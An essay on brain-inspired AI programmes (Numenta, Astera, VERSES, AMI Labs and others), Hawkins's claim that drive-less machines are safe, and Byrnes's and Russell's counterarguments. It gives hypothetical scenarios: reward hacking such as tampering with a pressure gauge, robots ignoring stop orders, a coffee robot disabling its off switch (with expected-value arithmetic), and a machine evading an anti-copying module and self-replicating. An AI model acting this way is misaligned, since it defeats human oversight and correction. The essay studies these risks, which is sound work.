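# How brain-inspired AI programmes treat safety and alignment

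## What is brain-inspired AI, and who is building it?

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence means trying to build more capable machines using principles that neuroscientists have found, or believe they have found, in brains. Most AI loosely qualifies, since artificial neural networks began as rough models of nerve cells. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system borrowed further from the brain by replaying past experience, as the hippocampus does, and learning in a way that resembled dopamine neurons. By about 2020, many in the field had moved away from brain-inspired approaches. Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT use the transformer, an architecture with little basis in neuroscience, and they improved mainly because developers gave them more data and computing power.

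A minority kept the brain as their main guide. They usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. The founders of some of these programmes also argue that a brain-like machine is harmless if nobody gives it the brain's drives, that engineers can build good drives and feelings into it, or that its design lets people see what it is doing. The strength of such claims depends partly on how much of the brain the machine copies.

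### Principles, circuits and whole brains

Most of the programmes borrow principles from the brain without copying its biology. One principle is sparse activity. Only a small share of the cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires at any moment, which saves energy and helps to keep memories separate. Another is prediction, where a system guesses its next input and learns from the error. A third is modular memory, which uses many small models instead of one big one.

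The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the Californian company Numenta, borrows only higher-level ideas from the brain, according to its *FAQ*. Numenta's earlier software stayed closer to nerve cells, using sparse codes and learning rules that real neurons could plausibly carry out. The current system's basic unit is a "learning module", which stands in for a cortical column, a small patch of cortex. The module learns an object by moving a sensor over it and storing what it finds at each location, much as a person gets to know a mug by running a finger round it in the dark. Several modules can work on the same object and pool their guesses. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, present this as an alternative to deep learning that would also complement it.

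Some projects start from the brain's circuits and copy them closely. According to The Standard's *Human brain cells that play Doom could power future computers* (2026), neuromorphic computing imitates parts of the brain's layout on silicon chips so that data travels less far between where it is stored and where it is processed. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Japan bases the layout of its software modules on the brain's regions and the connections between them. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences builds networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do.

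The boundary between borrowing ideas from the brain and copying it is blurry. Flourish, a start-up with money from Jeff Bezos, is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, but it wants to carry over only the mathematics to chips. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which relays a story from Wired, gives a timeline of 7 to 10 years for a full analogue of the human brain.

Full emulation would mean running a brain as software. Fitzgerald and colleagues define brain emulations as "computational instantiations of biological brains" and count them as a type of AGI. None of the nine programmes in the table below pursues emulation as its route to AI. The Human Brain Project came nearest, but it simulated brain tissue mostly for neuroscience and medicine. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) has a similar purpose. Its researchers scan people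 as they watch, listen to and describe natural scenes, and aim to build a predictive model of the human brain that will help treat brain disorders.

The difference matters a lot for safety. An emulation of a person would presumably have that person's motives, but a machine that borrows only a learning method from the cortex would have to get its motives from somewhere else.

### Rewards, models and goals

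Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Managers face a similar problem with staff. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they answer, they will answer many calls but end some before the customer has explained the problem.

The pay rule in that example acts as a reward function, which scores what happens to a learning agent and so shapes its goals. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, gives an example with higher stakes. Suppose programmers reward an AI for increasing the balance of a bank account. It may do useful work for a while, but once it is competent enough, it will discover that borrowing money or hacking the bank's website also increases the balance.

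A world model is a system's learned representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict and plan. People use one to cross a dark bedroom without walking into the bed, but knowing where the bed is doesn't give them a reason to cross the room. Machines also need more than a world model to have a reason to act. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that uses a learned model to plan its moves in games. Byrnes points out that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its programmers set the reward to zero for every outcome.

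Interpretability is how well people can work out what a system represents and why it acts as it does. A mechanical clock is highly interpretable because anyone with patience can open the case and follow the gears. A horse is much less interpretable because its rider learns what it tends to do but often has to guess why.

Homeostasis means keeping internal variables near set levels. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and thirst after a salty meal does it for the body. Some researchers want to give machines similar needs.

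Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. A surgeon and a novelist have different goals, but money and good health are useful to both. For an AI, the common means would include staying switched on, because it can do little to achieve its goal once it is off. Byrnes limits the thesis to agents that care about the state of the world well after they act, typically weeks or months later, because efforts to gain future options need time to become useful.

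### A large learner and a small set of drives

Most of the arguments about brain-like machines start from a two-part picture of the brain. A large part learns, and a smaller part, the product of evolution, supplies drives, which are innate motivations such as hunger, fear and sociability.

Byrnes (2026) describes this picture most explicitly in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. His "learning subsystem" fills more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, make up about 80%, and the cerebellum about another 10%. Byrnes says these parts "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs at first help the animal no more often than random outputs would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. His "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and sends the learning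 subsystem rewards and other training signals.

Squirrels and people have cortices with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other. The essay in Asterisk attributes this difference to the training signals. The steering subsystem needs its own senses to produce these signals. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, detects motion, faces and threats by mostly innate rules, before the cortex has learned to recognise faces.

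However, fixed rules cannot refer to things the animal has yet to learn about. No gene can specify which neurons will one day stand for "a scientist whose work I admire", yet people feel shame when they blunder in front of one. Byrnes's solution is a layer of learned predictors, which he calls "Thought Assessors". Each learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem from activity in the learning subsystem. Laughter is his best-developed example. Babies laugh by instinct at a hint of danger in a basically safe setting, as when a parent tickles them. A predictor that has learned which patterns of thought come before laughter can later trigger it in response to a joke, without touch or physical danger. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

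Jeff Hawkins, Numenta's co-founder, had already made nearly the same distinction for a general audience in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), whose first chapter is titled "Old Brain—New Brain". The old brain houses the drives, so it corresponds to Byrnes's steering subsystem. The new brain is the neocortex, the larger and more recent part of the cortex. It models the world and corresponds to the learning subsystem.

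Byrnes's division of the brain doesn't exactly match Hawkins's, because Byrnes also counts the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum among the learning parts, and none of these belongs to the neocortex. He also dislikes the words "old" and "new", because the earliest vertebrates already had simpler versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. The two disagree more about motives. Byrnes traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, to the steering subsystem, whereas Hawkins uses the division to argue that a machine with only a new brain would be safe.

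### The dispute over the cortex

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex learns from scratch. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and much less from clever learning algorithms. On this view, animals learn fast because they are born with highly structured wiring. A genome is far too small to list every connection, so it must hold a compressed recipe, which Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) develops the idea in artificial networks. It cites monkeys' fear of snakes soon after birth as an example of innate behaviour.

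Byrnes can accept the monkey example, because a fear of snakes could come from the brainstem and leave the cortex with everything still to learn. He objects that Zador's 2019 paper treats the brain as one undifferentiated system. Oddly, Byrnes reasons from the same limit on genome size to nearly the opposite conclusion. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte. He infers that the fine wiring is probably random, so the cells downstream have to learn to interpret the signals they receive. The size of the genome can't settle which view is right, because either compression or randomness would get around the limit.

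Studies of very young brains help somewhat more. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports brain scans showing that all three cortical regions that respond to scenes in adults also do so within the first nine months of life. This was true even of infants under five months and those who could not yet crawl. A few weeks of passive looking are therefore enough for these responses to appear. The responses could still be learned, since Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds to learn from.

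Researchers at UC Santa Cruz (2025) recorded from organoids, tiny models of human brain tissue, and found that the earliest firing follows structured patterns without any sensory input. The university presents this as a sign that the brain comes preconfigured. It may be, but Byrnes's hypothesis allows for inborn learning rules and a large-scale wiring plan, and orderly firing could reflect those without yet being useful to an animal.

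*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review, is closer to Byrnes's view. It argues that specialised regions emerge from a general-purpose architecture together with experience. Newborn macaques have no face regions in the cortex and need to see faces to develop them, although newborn primates already prefer to look at face-like images. This is what one would expect if an innate mechanism outside the cortex directs the gaze and the cortex learns from the resulting visual input. The review also notes that people blind from birth have cortical regions specific to categories, including faces, so visual experience cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence seems to favour a cortex with plenty of inborn structure and rather little inborn knowledge, but most of it concerns vision, and the question remains open.

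If the cortex learns from scratch, a machine that copies it will learn concepts that nobody has labelled. A programmer who wants the machine to be helpful cannot just write code that refers to helpfulness, because nobody knows in advance where in the machine that concept will be stored. If the cortex instead has inborn content, a copy might include inclinations that its makers did not intend.

### The programmes

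The best-known programme has split in two. In January 2025, Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project would become an independent nonprofit with seven full-time employees, led by the neuroscientist Viviane Clay, while Numenta would apply its technology to deep learning. Hawkins and the Gates Foundation fund the Project. Its quarterly review, *2026/04* (2026), lists 197 merged code changes and a new staff engineer for the first three months of 2026.

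Two other programmes no longer exist in their original form. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022 and divided its staff between the robotics company Intrinsic and DeepMind. The Human Brain Project's European Union funding ended in 2023. The survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues, which uses data from 2020, lists the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and the Chinese group as active. Conscium and AMI Labs were founded too late to be included.

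The Astera Institute, a foundation, employs Byrnes, who works remotely from Boston. AMI Labs has the weakest claim to the label "brain-inspired", but the Asterisk essay notes that the two-part picture overlaps substantially with the design that AMI Labs' founder, Yann LeCun, has proposed for general AI.

| Programme | Where, and status | Approach | Stance on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project | California; separate organisations since 2025, the Project active in April 2026 | Learning through movement, after the cortical column (the Project); efficient deep learning (Numenta) | Hawkins: a machine without the brain's drives poses no existential threat |
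| Vicarious | California; part of Alphabet since 2022 | Principles of the visual cortex for vision and robotics | Co-founder Dileep George sees little need to plan safety far ahead |
| Astera Institute | California; Byrnes revised his safety series in January 2026 | Research on brain-like AGI alongside alignment research | Byrnes: dangerous by default until someone works out what reward function to use |
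| VERSES | Los Angeles; public company since 2022 | Active inference, Karl Friston's account of perception and action as the reduction of surprise relative to a model and its preferred outcomes | Explicit models make a system explainable |
| AMI Labs | Paris; LeCun's company since he left Meta in late 2025 | World models that predict in abstract terms and support planning | Engineers can build in safe objectives and guardrails |
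| Whole Brain Architecture Initiative | Tokyo; nonprofit since 2015, active in the 2020 survey | Software modules that follow the brain's anatomy | Likeness to the brain makes AI easier to understand and to live with |
| Human Brain Project | Lausanne; ran from 2013 to 2023 | Brain simulation and shared research infrastructure | A matter of research ethics more than of controlling AGI |
| Brain-inspired AI group, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing; active in the 2020 survey | Spiking neural networks | Machines need empathy and a sense of self to behave morally |
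| Conscium | London; company since 2024 | Neuromorphic computing, machine consciousness, tests for AI agents | Machines that can suffer are a risk in themselves, and AI agents need verification |

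## Is a machine safe if the brain's drives are left out?

Jeff Hawkins argues that intelligence and drives come from different parts of the brain, and that engineers need to copy only the part that provides intelligence. He thinks the fear of intelligent machines comes from a misunderstanding of intelligence. Humans are clever but also frightened, greedy and keen to stay alive, so it is easy to imagine that a clever machine would be too.

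Hawkins has held this view since at least 2014. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) quotes a news summary of a talk in which he assured his audience that AI isn't inherently dangerous. He presents the view most fully in *A Thousand Brains*, whose eleventh chapter is titled "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence". Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the book in 2021, shares most of Hawkins's picture of the brain and credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. But he thinks the chapter on risk is wrong, and their dispute is mostly about what follows from the neuroscience.

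### The argument

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world. In people, this is the work of the neocortex.
2. A model has no goals of its own.
3. Fear, greed and the wish to survive come from older parts of the brain.
4. Engineers choose which parts to copy. The neocortex is useful to them and the old drives are not.
5. So an intelligent machine will have no motive to harm people unless somebody goes out of their way to supply one.

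Hawkins gave this definition of intelligence in *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book. He compared the brain's model to an architect's model of a house, which lets people look at the house from any side or work out how far the garage is from the swimming pool. The comparison also suggests why a model might be harmless, since it can contain facts about the house without containing any motive to act on them.

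In an earlier conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in 2019, Jeff Hawkins granted that nobody can understand the neocortex completely in isolation, but he thought that knowing a few of its interfaces to the older parts of the brain was enough to understand a lot of it.

The blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI* describes how Hawkins defended the argument when Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, challenged it. Harris said that with such complexity, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins agreed there was a risk but denied it was existential, arguing that machines would have only the brain people gave them.

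### What Hawkins concedes

Hawkins allows that people could misuse intelligent machines. He compares the neocortex to a map, which people can use for good or ill. In the 2014 talk he also singled out the ability to self-replicate as dangerous.

He accepts that a useful machine needs goals. His example is a team of construction robots sent to Mars, which would be useless if they sat idle all day. He also expects engineers to add safeguards like the one in his car, which normally responds to the pedals but brakes by itself if he is about to hit something.

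In 2019, after hearing the first Fridman interview, Byrnes complained that Hawkins had apparently never heard the arguments for existential risk explained correctly. By 2021 that complaint no longer applied, because the book accurately describes the worry about misaligned goals. It calls this the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine does what people ask but treats a later order to stop as an obstacle to the first request. Hawkins thinks this would require two improbable things. Engineers would have to build a machine that accepts one request and ignores all later ones, and the machine would have to command enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it.

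Hawkins's later interviews suggest that he has not become more worried about machines. After ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, Sima interviewed him for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News in *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, a headline that states his view. The Trajectory's *Jeff Hawkins*, from a podcast series about what should come after humanity, is about building an AGI that would preserve knowledge and outlive people. Hawkins does take human extinction seriously, but he looks for the danger in human intelligence rather than in machines, as in the thirteenth chapter of his book, "The Existential Risks of Human Intelligence".

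Some of Hawkins's readers go further than he does. In *On the "dangers" of "AI"*, a user of the Thousand Brains Project's forum credits Hawkins with being the first person they came across who didn't expect AI to want to destroy the world. The user found the usual fear insulting because they took it to mean that intelligence itself is the danger. This is one user's opinion, not a statement by the Project. The objection also doesn't apply to Byrnes, who agrees with Hawkins that intelligence and motivation are separate but thinks the danger lies in the motivation.

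### Why the robots would start work

Suppose Hawkins's robots have landed on Mars with excellent artificial neocortices. They can predict how soil will behave under a load and how fast air will escape through a crack. Someone on Earth now instructs them to build a habitat.

The instruction adds a fact to the robots' model of the world, that people on Earth want a habitat. By Hawkins's own account, a fact in a model is not a reason to act. Someone who finds a stranger's shopping list learns what the stranger wants, but doesn't usually go and buy it. To act on the instruction, the robots need something besides the model that motivates them to follow instructions. The game-playing program MuZero needs its reward for the same reason.

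People who admired Hawkins's work saw this early. In *Response to Jeff Hawkins interview*, posted to a mailing list for Numenta's software, Bender (2015) wrote that an isolated cortex "can cause nothing". He expected the software to need some counterpart of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help to select actions. He added that it would not have to resemble anything human. This is a fair point in Hawkins's favour, because an action selector doesn't need to include lust or a fear of death.

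The robots would need a drive before they received any instructions. Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people learn mainly through movement, as when they get to know a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors. A robot that learns this way has to choose which door to open next, and its model of the rooms it has already seen doesn't determine that choice. Engineers could have it wander at random, which would be slow. They could also send it wherever its predictions are worst, which would probably work better, but that would give it a drive that looks a lot like curiosity.

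Hawkins explains where people's preferences come from through an imagined conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex calmly reports two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that in effect tell the neocortex to drop the plan to cross the field.

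Byrnes redraws this story as a diagram with two boxes, one for the learning algorithm, which proposes plans, and one for a "Judge", which scores them. He thinks this is a good start and that engineers could build a goal-seeking machine along these lines. However, the Judge in the story is the old brain, the part engineers were supposed to leave out. They can leave out the fear of tigers, but they still need something to score plans in its place, and they have to decide which plans it should score highly. That decision is the alignment problem, which the argument from the neocortex leaves unsolved.

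A reader of Byrnes's review who had studied neuroscience doubted that the brain's parts can be separated even this cleanly. In his view, the striatum helps to select thoughts as well as movements, and the cerebellum smooths abstract thinking, so a general learning algorithm would probably need at least some of the loops through these regions. If he is right, engineers can't build a capable machine by copying the neocortex alone. They still wouldn't have to copy hunger or fear, so the objection weakens Hawkins's account of the anatomy more than it weakens his conclusion.

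### Where the robots' preferences come from

Byrnes asks what code should go in the Judge box so that the robots want to build the habitat. A simple piece of code won't be able to recognise a habitat. But if the Judge understands the world as well as the robots do, he argues, it will need motives of its own, and the engineers will again have to work out how to create the right ones.

The engineers would have to settle for rewarding something that simple code can measure. They might choose the volume of sealed space at a breathable pressure, in cubic metres. This would work as long as building habitats was the easiest way to increase the reward, but it would also reward the robots for inflating empty tanks or tampering with the pressure gauge.

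Byrnes also gives a larger-scale version of his bank-balance example, in which shareholders force a company to use a machine chief executive whose Judge rewards only a higher share price. Within a year or two, the machine has learned how to hack the stock exchange. Byrnes expects readers to object that this was predictable, and he asks them which goal they would use instead and how they would code it. He uses the term "outer misalignment" for this kind of failure, in which the rule in the Judge box differs from what people want.

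The robots also need preferences about things that no engineer thought of. In Byrnes's version of the Mars job, they need a machine to make oxygen, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant they don't have. The Judge has to encourage them to think about lubricants for a while, even though it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes proposes letting approval spread backwards from the goal. When the robots imagine a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to the habitat, the Judge stores their pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as good. It later does the same for the gear, then the lubricant. Byrnes believes the human brain has exactly this kind of mechanism.

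By this stage the robots want a lubricant, although nobody wrote that preference down. Their makers would usually hope for this, since a robot that couldn't form subgoals would be little use on Mars. However, the stored scores can differ from the scores the Judge would give if it were shown the results. Similarly, people who save for a house sometimes come to like having money for its own sake. Byrnes calls this inner misalignment and uses Hawkins himself as an example, since Hawkins's book has a subsection on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins fully supports its doing so.

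That subsection poses a problem for the claim that a neocortex has no goals, because something must make the neocortex resist. Byrnes thinks the resistance also comes from innate drives, but indirectly. Someone may turn down candy because they like to think of themselves as a person who doesn't eat it, and he traces that liking to social instincts. If he is wrong and the neocortex has its own motives, leaving out the old brain won't remove them. If he is right, a learning system can come to work against the drives that gave it its goals, and engineers who supply a substitute for those drives should expect that their robots might work against the substitute too.

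Byrnes's claim that a clever Judge would need its own motives is weaker. Another reader of the review objected that the Judge could be a complicated neural network, trained to recognise good and bad plans, which would need no motives at all. Byrnes accepted this. He said he had kept the Judge simple for readers new to the subject, and that his remaining question was how to train such a network. One could show it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it, but he didn't know whether that would work. His case therefore rests on the lack of a known method, not on proof that such a Judge is impossible to build. He argues that nobody should call the problem solvable before they have a better idea of the solution, but he doesn't claim that things will definitely go wrong.

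In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, a member rejected the statement that motivation is an unsolved problem. He pointed out that the basal ganglia run a reinforcement learning algorithm, and that the reward and punishment signals it takes as inputs are the real source of motivation. Byrnes's own theory is much the same. For the robots, though, this leaves the question open, because someone still has to decide which events on Mars will send a reward signal. Whether engineers can write such rules by hand is a separate and large question.

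### Stopping the robots

When the job is half done, a geologist on Earth notices that the habitat is on unstable ground, and the engineers send an order to stop. Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts the first request but ignores the second.

The robots could carry on after an order to stop even if nobody designed them to. Their model registers the order, but what they do next depends on how the Judge scores stopping. If it scores only progress on the habitat, stopping gets a low score and the robots have a reason to continue. An omission in the scoring rule is therefore enough to cause trouble. Whether it would also give the robots a reason to protect themselves is part of a larger dispute.

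Engineers can include obedience in the rule, and Byrnes agrees that they should. But the robots' desire to obey would then need a source, just as their desire for the habitat did. The engineers would have to make the Judge favour doing what people currently ask, using whatever concept of "what people ask" the robots had formed.

In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser linked to his reply to Hawkins. Muehlhauser is a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He listed four topics for the reply: self-replication, anthropomorphic AI, timelines and the intelligence explosion, which is the idea that AI systems could improve their own designs faster and faster. Anthropomorphic AI is central to the disagreement. Hawkins's argument works well against people who picture a machine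 with human emotions, but the robots on the unstable ground are a problem even though they have no emotions.

Hawkins's timelines have been short. According to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, he expected in 2014 to finish reverse engineering the cortex in less than five years. By 2019 he was predicting machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years. The first date has passed, and the second may prove just as optimistic. But someone who believes either estimate can't give the common reply that AGI is too far off for anyone to work on its motives yet.

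Hawkins's concession about self-replication is bigger than it looks. He treats self-replication as a feature that engineers would have to add on purpose, which is reasonable for a metal robot that would need a factory to make another. But software is easy to copy, and any machine that can write programs and use a network is already close to being able to copy itself. Leaving out that ability would mean leaving out many useful skills.

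This makes the safeguards more important. Byrnes imagines a module that detects and blocks a machine's attempts to copy its own source code. He would install it, particularly for the early period when the machine is still learning and might do something dangerous by accident. But the module is simple code that doesn't understand the world. A machine that is much more intelligent than the module and has some reason to copy itself will look for a way round it. A car's automatic brakes don't have this problem because the car isn't trying to defeat them. Byrnes concludes that the safeguard would last only if the machine's own motives favoured keeping it, in which case the machine might even repair it.

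The alternative is a barrier that no machine could get through. Byrnes describes a proposal by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues for several stages of airtight boxes, Faraday cages to block radio signals, and laser interlocks. He finds it very funny but allows that it could work. This kind of containment would not help much on Mars, because the robots there have to work outside.

Hawkins makes a stronger case for his second improbability. He argues that a machine would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport to prevent people from stopping it. Societies already guard against humans having this kind of power. No one person controls the whole internet, and launching a nuclear missile takes several people. A few disobedient robots on Mars could waste a fortune and kill the habitat's first residents, but it is hard to see how they could threaten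 everyone on Earth.

Byrnes's story about a machine chief executive partly answers this. The machine starts with control of one company, copies itself across the internet, earns money, and hires freelancers who mix and post chemicals without knowing they are helping to make a virus. The story is an illustration rather than evidence, and every step assumes great competence. But it shows that a machine wouldn't have to begin with control over the world's infrastructure, because it could acquire resources gradually from people who noticed nothing odd. How likely this is depends on how capable the machine becomes, and the point about drives is irrelevant to that.

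### A machine that only answers questions

Hawkins's position is strongest if engineers give up the robots and use the world model only to answer questions, an arrangement that safety researchers call tool AI or an oracle. People would ask how to build a habitat on Mars, read the plans, and decide what to do, so the preferences at each step would come from them. This is closest to what Hawkins means by a map, and it would avoid much of the trouble with the Judge.

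Byrnes was "enamored" with this idea, in his word, for a month or two. He lost enthusiasm because he came to think it offered weaker guarantees of safety than he had first believed. He also doubted that people would be satisfied with it, since they want robots to work for them. He thought they would hold back from building machines with goals only if they had rock-solid proof that such machines would cause a catastrophe.

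Byrnes's most interesting reason for doubting that the drives can be left out is that a system that learns only to predict might not be clever enough. He thinks that people choose their thoughts partly by how rewarding they expect each one to be. A system without rewards could still give the kind of answer that comes to people immediately. Harder questions would require strategies, such as breaking a problem into parts or giving up on a dead end, and he suspects that the system can't learn these well without rewards. If he is right, it would need a standard for choosing which thoughts are worth having, and the engineers would again have to supply it.

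He called this a suspicion. In 2021 he used GPT-3 as his comparison, and language models have become far more capable since. But developers now commonly train them with rewards as well as on prediction, so the improvement doesn't show how far prediction alone could have gone.

Even if a pure question-answerer were clever enough, it would be slow to use. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so robots on Mars that had no goals and waited for a person to choose each action might stand still for three quarters of an hour between steps. People could approve a whole day's work at once, but the robots would then need some way of deciding what to do if a drill jammed. Saving time means letting the robots make more choices, which requires them to have preferences.

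A compromise is to give each robot a goal narrow in scope and time, such as digging one trench by this evening and then stopping. This may be the most promising version of Hawkins's position. Instrumental convergence, in the limited form Byrnes gives it, doesn't apply here, because a robot whose only goal is today's trench would gain little from a long struggle with its supervisors. Its engineers would still have to define the task properly, but the damage from a mistake would probably be limited to the trench.

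But building a habitat takes months, and somebody has to plan how the trenches, gears and oxygen machines will fit together. If people do the planning, they lose much of the benefit of having an intelligent machine. To hand that job over too, they will need a machine that cares whether the habitat is standing next year.

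## Does a goal bring self-preservation when no survival instinct is built in?

A robot with the goal of keeping its habitat standing next year also has a reason to keep itself working, because the habitat will need repairs. If this reasoning holds, engineers could build a robot that resists being switched off without giving it any survival instinct.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, don't expect a goal to bring self-preservation with it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay on Scientific American's blog network, they separate intelligence from drives much as Hawkins does, and write that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They argue more from evolution than from anatomy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they say, but AI systems never went through it, so they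 didn't need to develop one, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

They support this with other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. That is plausible, but the essay treats survival and dominance almost as one drive, and a female elephant with no interest in rank will still run from a fire. The essay also doesn't consider what a machine might do to reach a goal that people have set for it, which was its critics' first objection.

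### The argument on Facebook

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the public argument that followed in October 2019. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that a machine with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because it couldn't make money once shut down. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, then restated the objection as a toy problem.

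Russell's problem is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, although the robot has no built-in hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

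Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said that the robot's interest in survival would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He thought that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that only someone incompetent would leave no way to add more later. He added that people could attack the machine physically, as a virus can kill a person far cleverer than itself, or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. He said the second machine would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

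The physical attack and the guardian machine are about who would win a fight, so they don't address Russell's claim that the robot would have a reason to start one. Zador did challenge that claim, asking who said that switching off the human was optimal. He argued that an ordinary robot would risk retaliation, while an omnipotent one could protect itself more gently, for example by putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that switching off the human was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

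Zador then compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural or likely. By this point the two were arguing about different things, since Russell had shown that a harmless goal can produce dangerous behaviour in at least one case, and Zador doubted that the case was typical.

LeCun added that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, and cited as evidence that orangutans don't dominate each other. But orangutans live mostly alone and gain little by dominating others, so Russell's theory wouldn't predict that they would try.

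### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off first. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.8. Disabling the switch makes delivery certain but subtracts 0.05, perhaps for wasted battery. That option is worth 0.95, so the robot disables the switch. More generally, it will do this whenever p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that someone switches it off, V is the value it would then lose, and c is the value it gives up to prevent that.

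Russell could say "however small" because pressing the button in his version carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot will leave the switch alone if the chance of a switch-off is below 0.05. The retaliation Zador describes also makes tampering less worthwhile. If tampering with the switch carried a 0.3 chance that people would destroy the robot before it delivered the coffee, tampering would be worth only 0.65. So Zador is right that a weak robot will often do better to accept the switch. However, this protects people only because the robot is weak, so the protection shrinks as robots become more capable.

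LeCun's safeguards are penalties in the robot's objective. Any penalty above 0.15 for disabling the switch reverses the robot's choice. With a penalty of 0.2, disabling the switch is worth 0.75 and leaving it alone is worth 0.8. LeCun compared worrying about machines without such penalties to worrying about cars without brakes, arguing that nobody would be foolish enough to build them.

But the penalty applies only to what the engineers described. If locking the kitchen door reduces the value of the task by only 0.08, the robot can keep everyone away from the switch without touching it, and that plan is worth 0.92. If the engineers add a penalty for locking doors, the robot might make the coffee at four in the morning, when everyone who could stop it is asleep. Richard Mallah, another participant in the Facebook debate, said that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective.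 The penalty also has to grow with the stakes. If the task is worth 100 instead of 1, the robot gains 20 by avoiding the switch-off, and a penalty of 0.2 makes almost no difference. Even an enormous penalty would protect only the switch, and the robot could still lock the door.

LeCun answered that people could correct such mistakes as they appeared. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his own point, because a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since problems had emerged and Facebook had dealt with them.

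By the end, they disagreed less than it had first seemed. LeCun suggested they might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio was more worried than LeCun about relying on corrections, because as agents become more powerful, each mistake would do more harm and leave less time to react.

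### When the robot looks further ahead

LeCun's point that the robot loses interest in survival after delivering the coffee is sound for a single cup. Suppose disabling the switch takes half the morning and reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5. The robot would get 0.5 by disabling the switch and 0.8 by leaving it alone, so it would leave it alone. Now suppose it has to make coffee every day, and a switch-off on the first morning would be permanent. With three cups to make, disabling the switch is worth 2.5 and leaving it alone is worth 2.4, so the robot disables it. With a hundred cups, the values are 99.5 and 80.

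This is why Byrnes limits instrumental convergence to agents with preferences about the fairly distant future, which he calls consequentialist preferences. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he rejects the idea of building machines without any such preferences, because the engineers might fail, and if they succeeded, the machine would achieve little and lose out to a less cautious competitor's machine. He also rejects the view that a powerful machine must have only consequentialist preferences, since people have both kinds of preference and still developed science and a global economy. He thinks brain-like AGI could have both too, but that researchers still need to figure out how.

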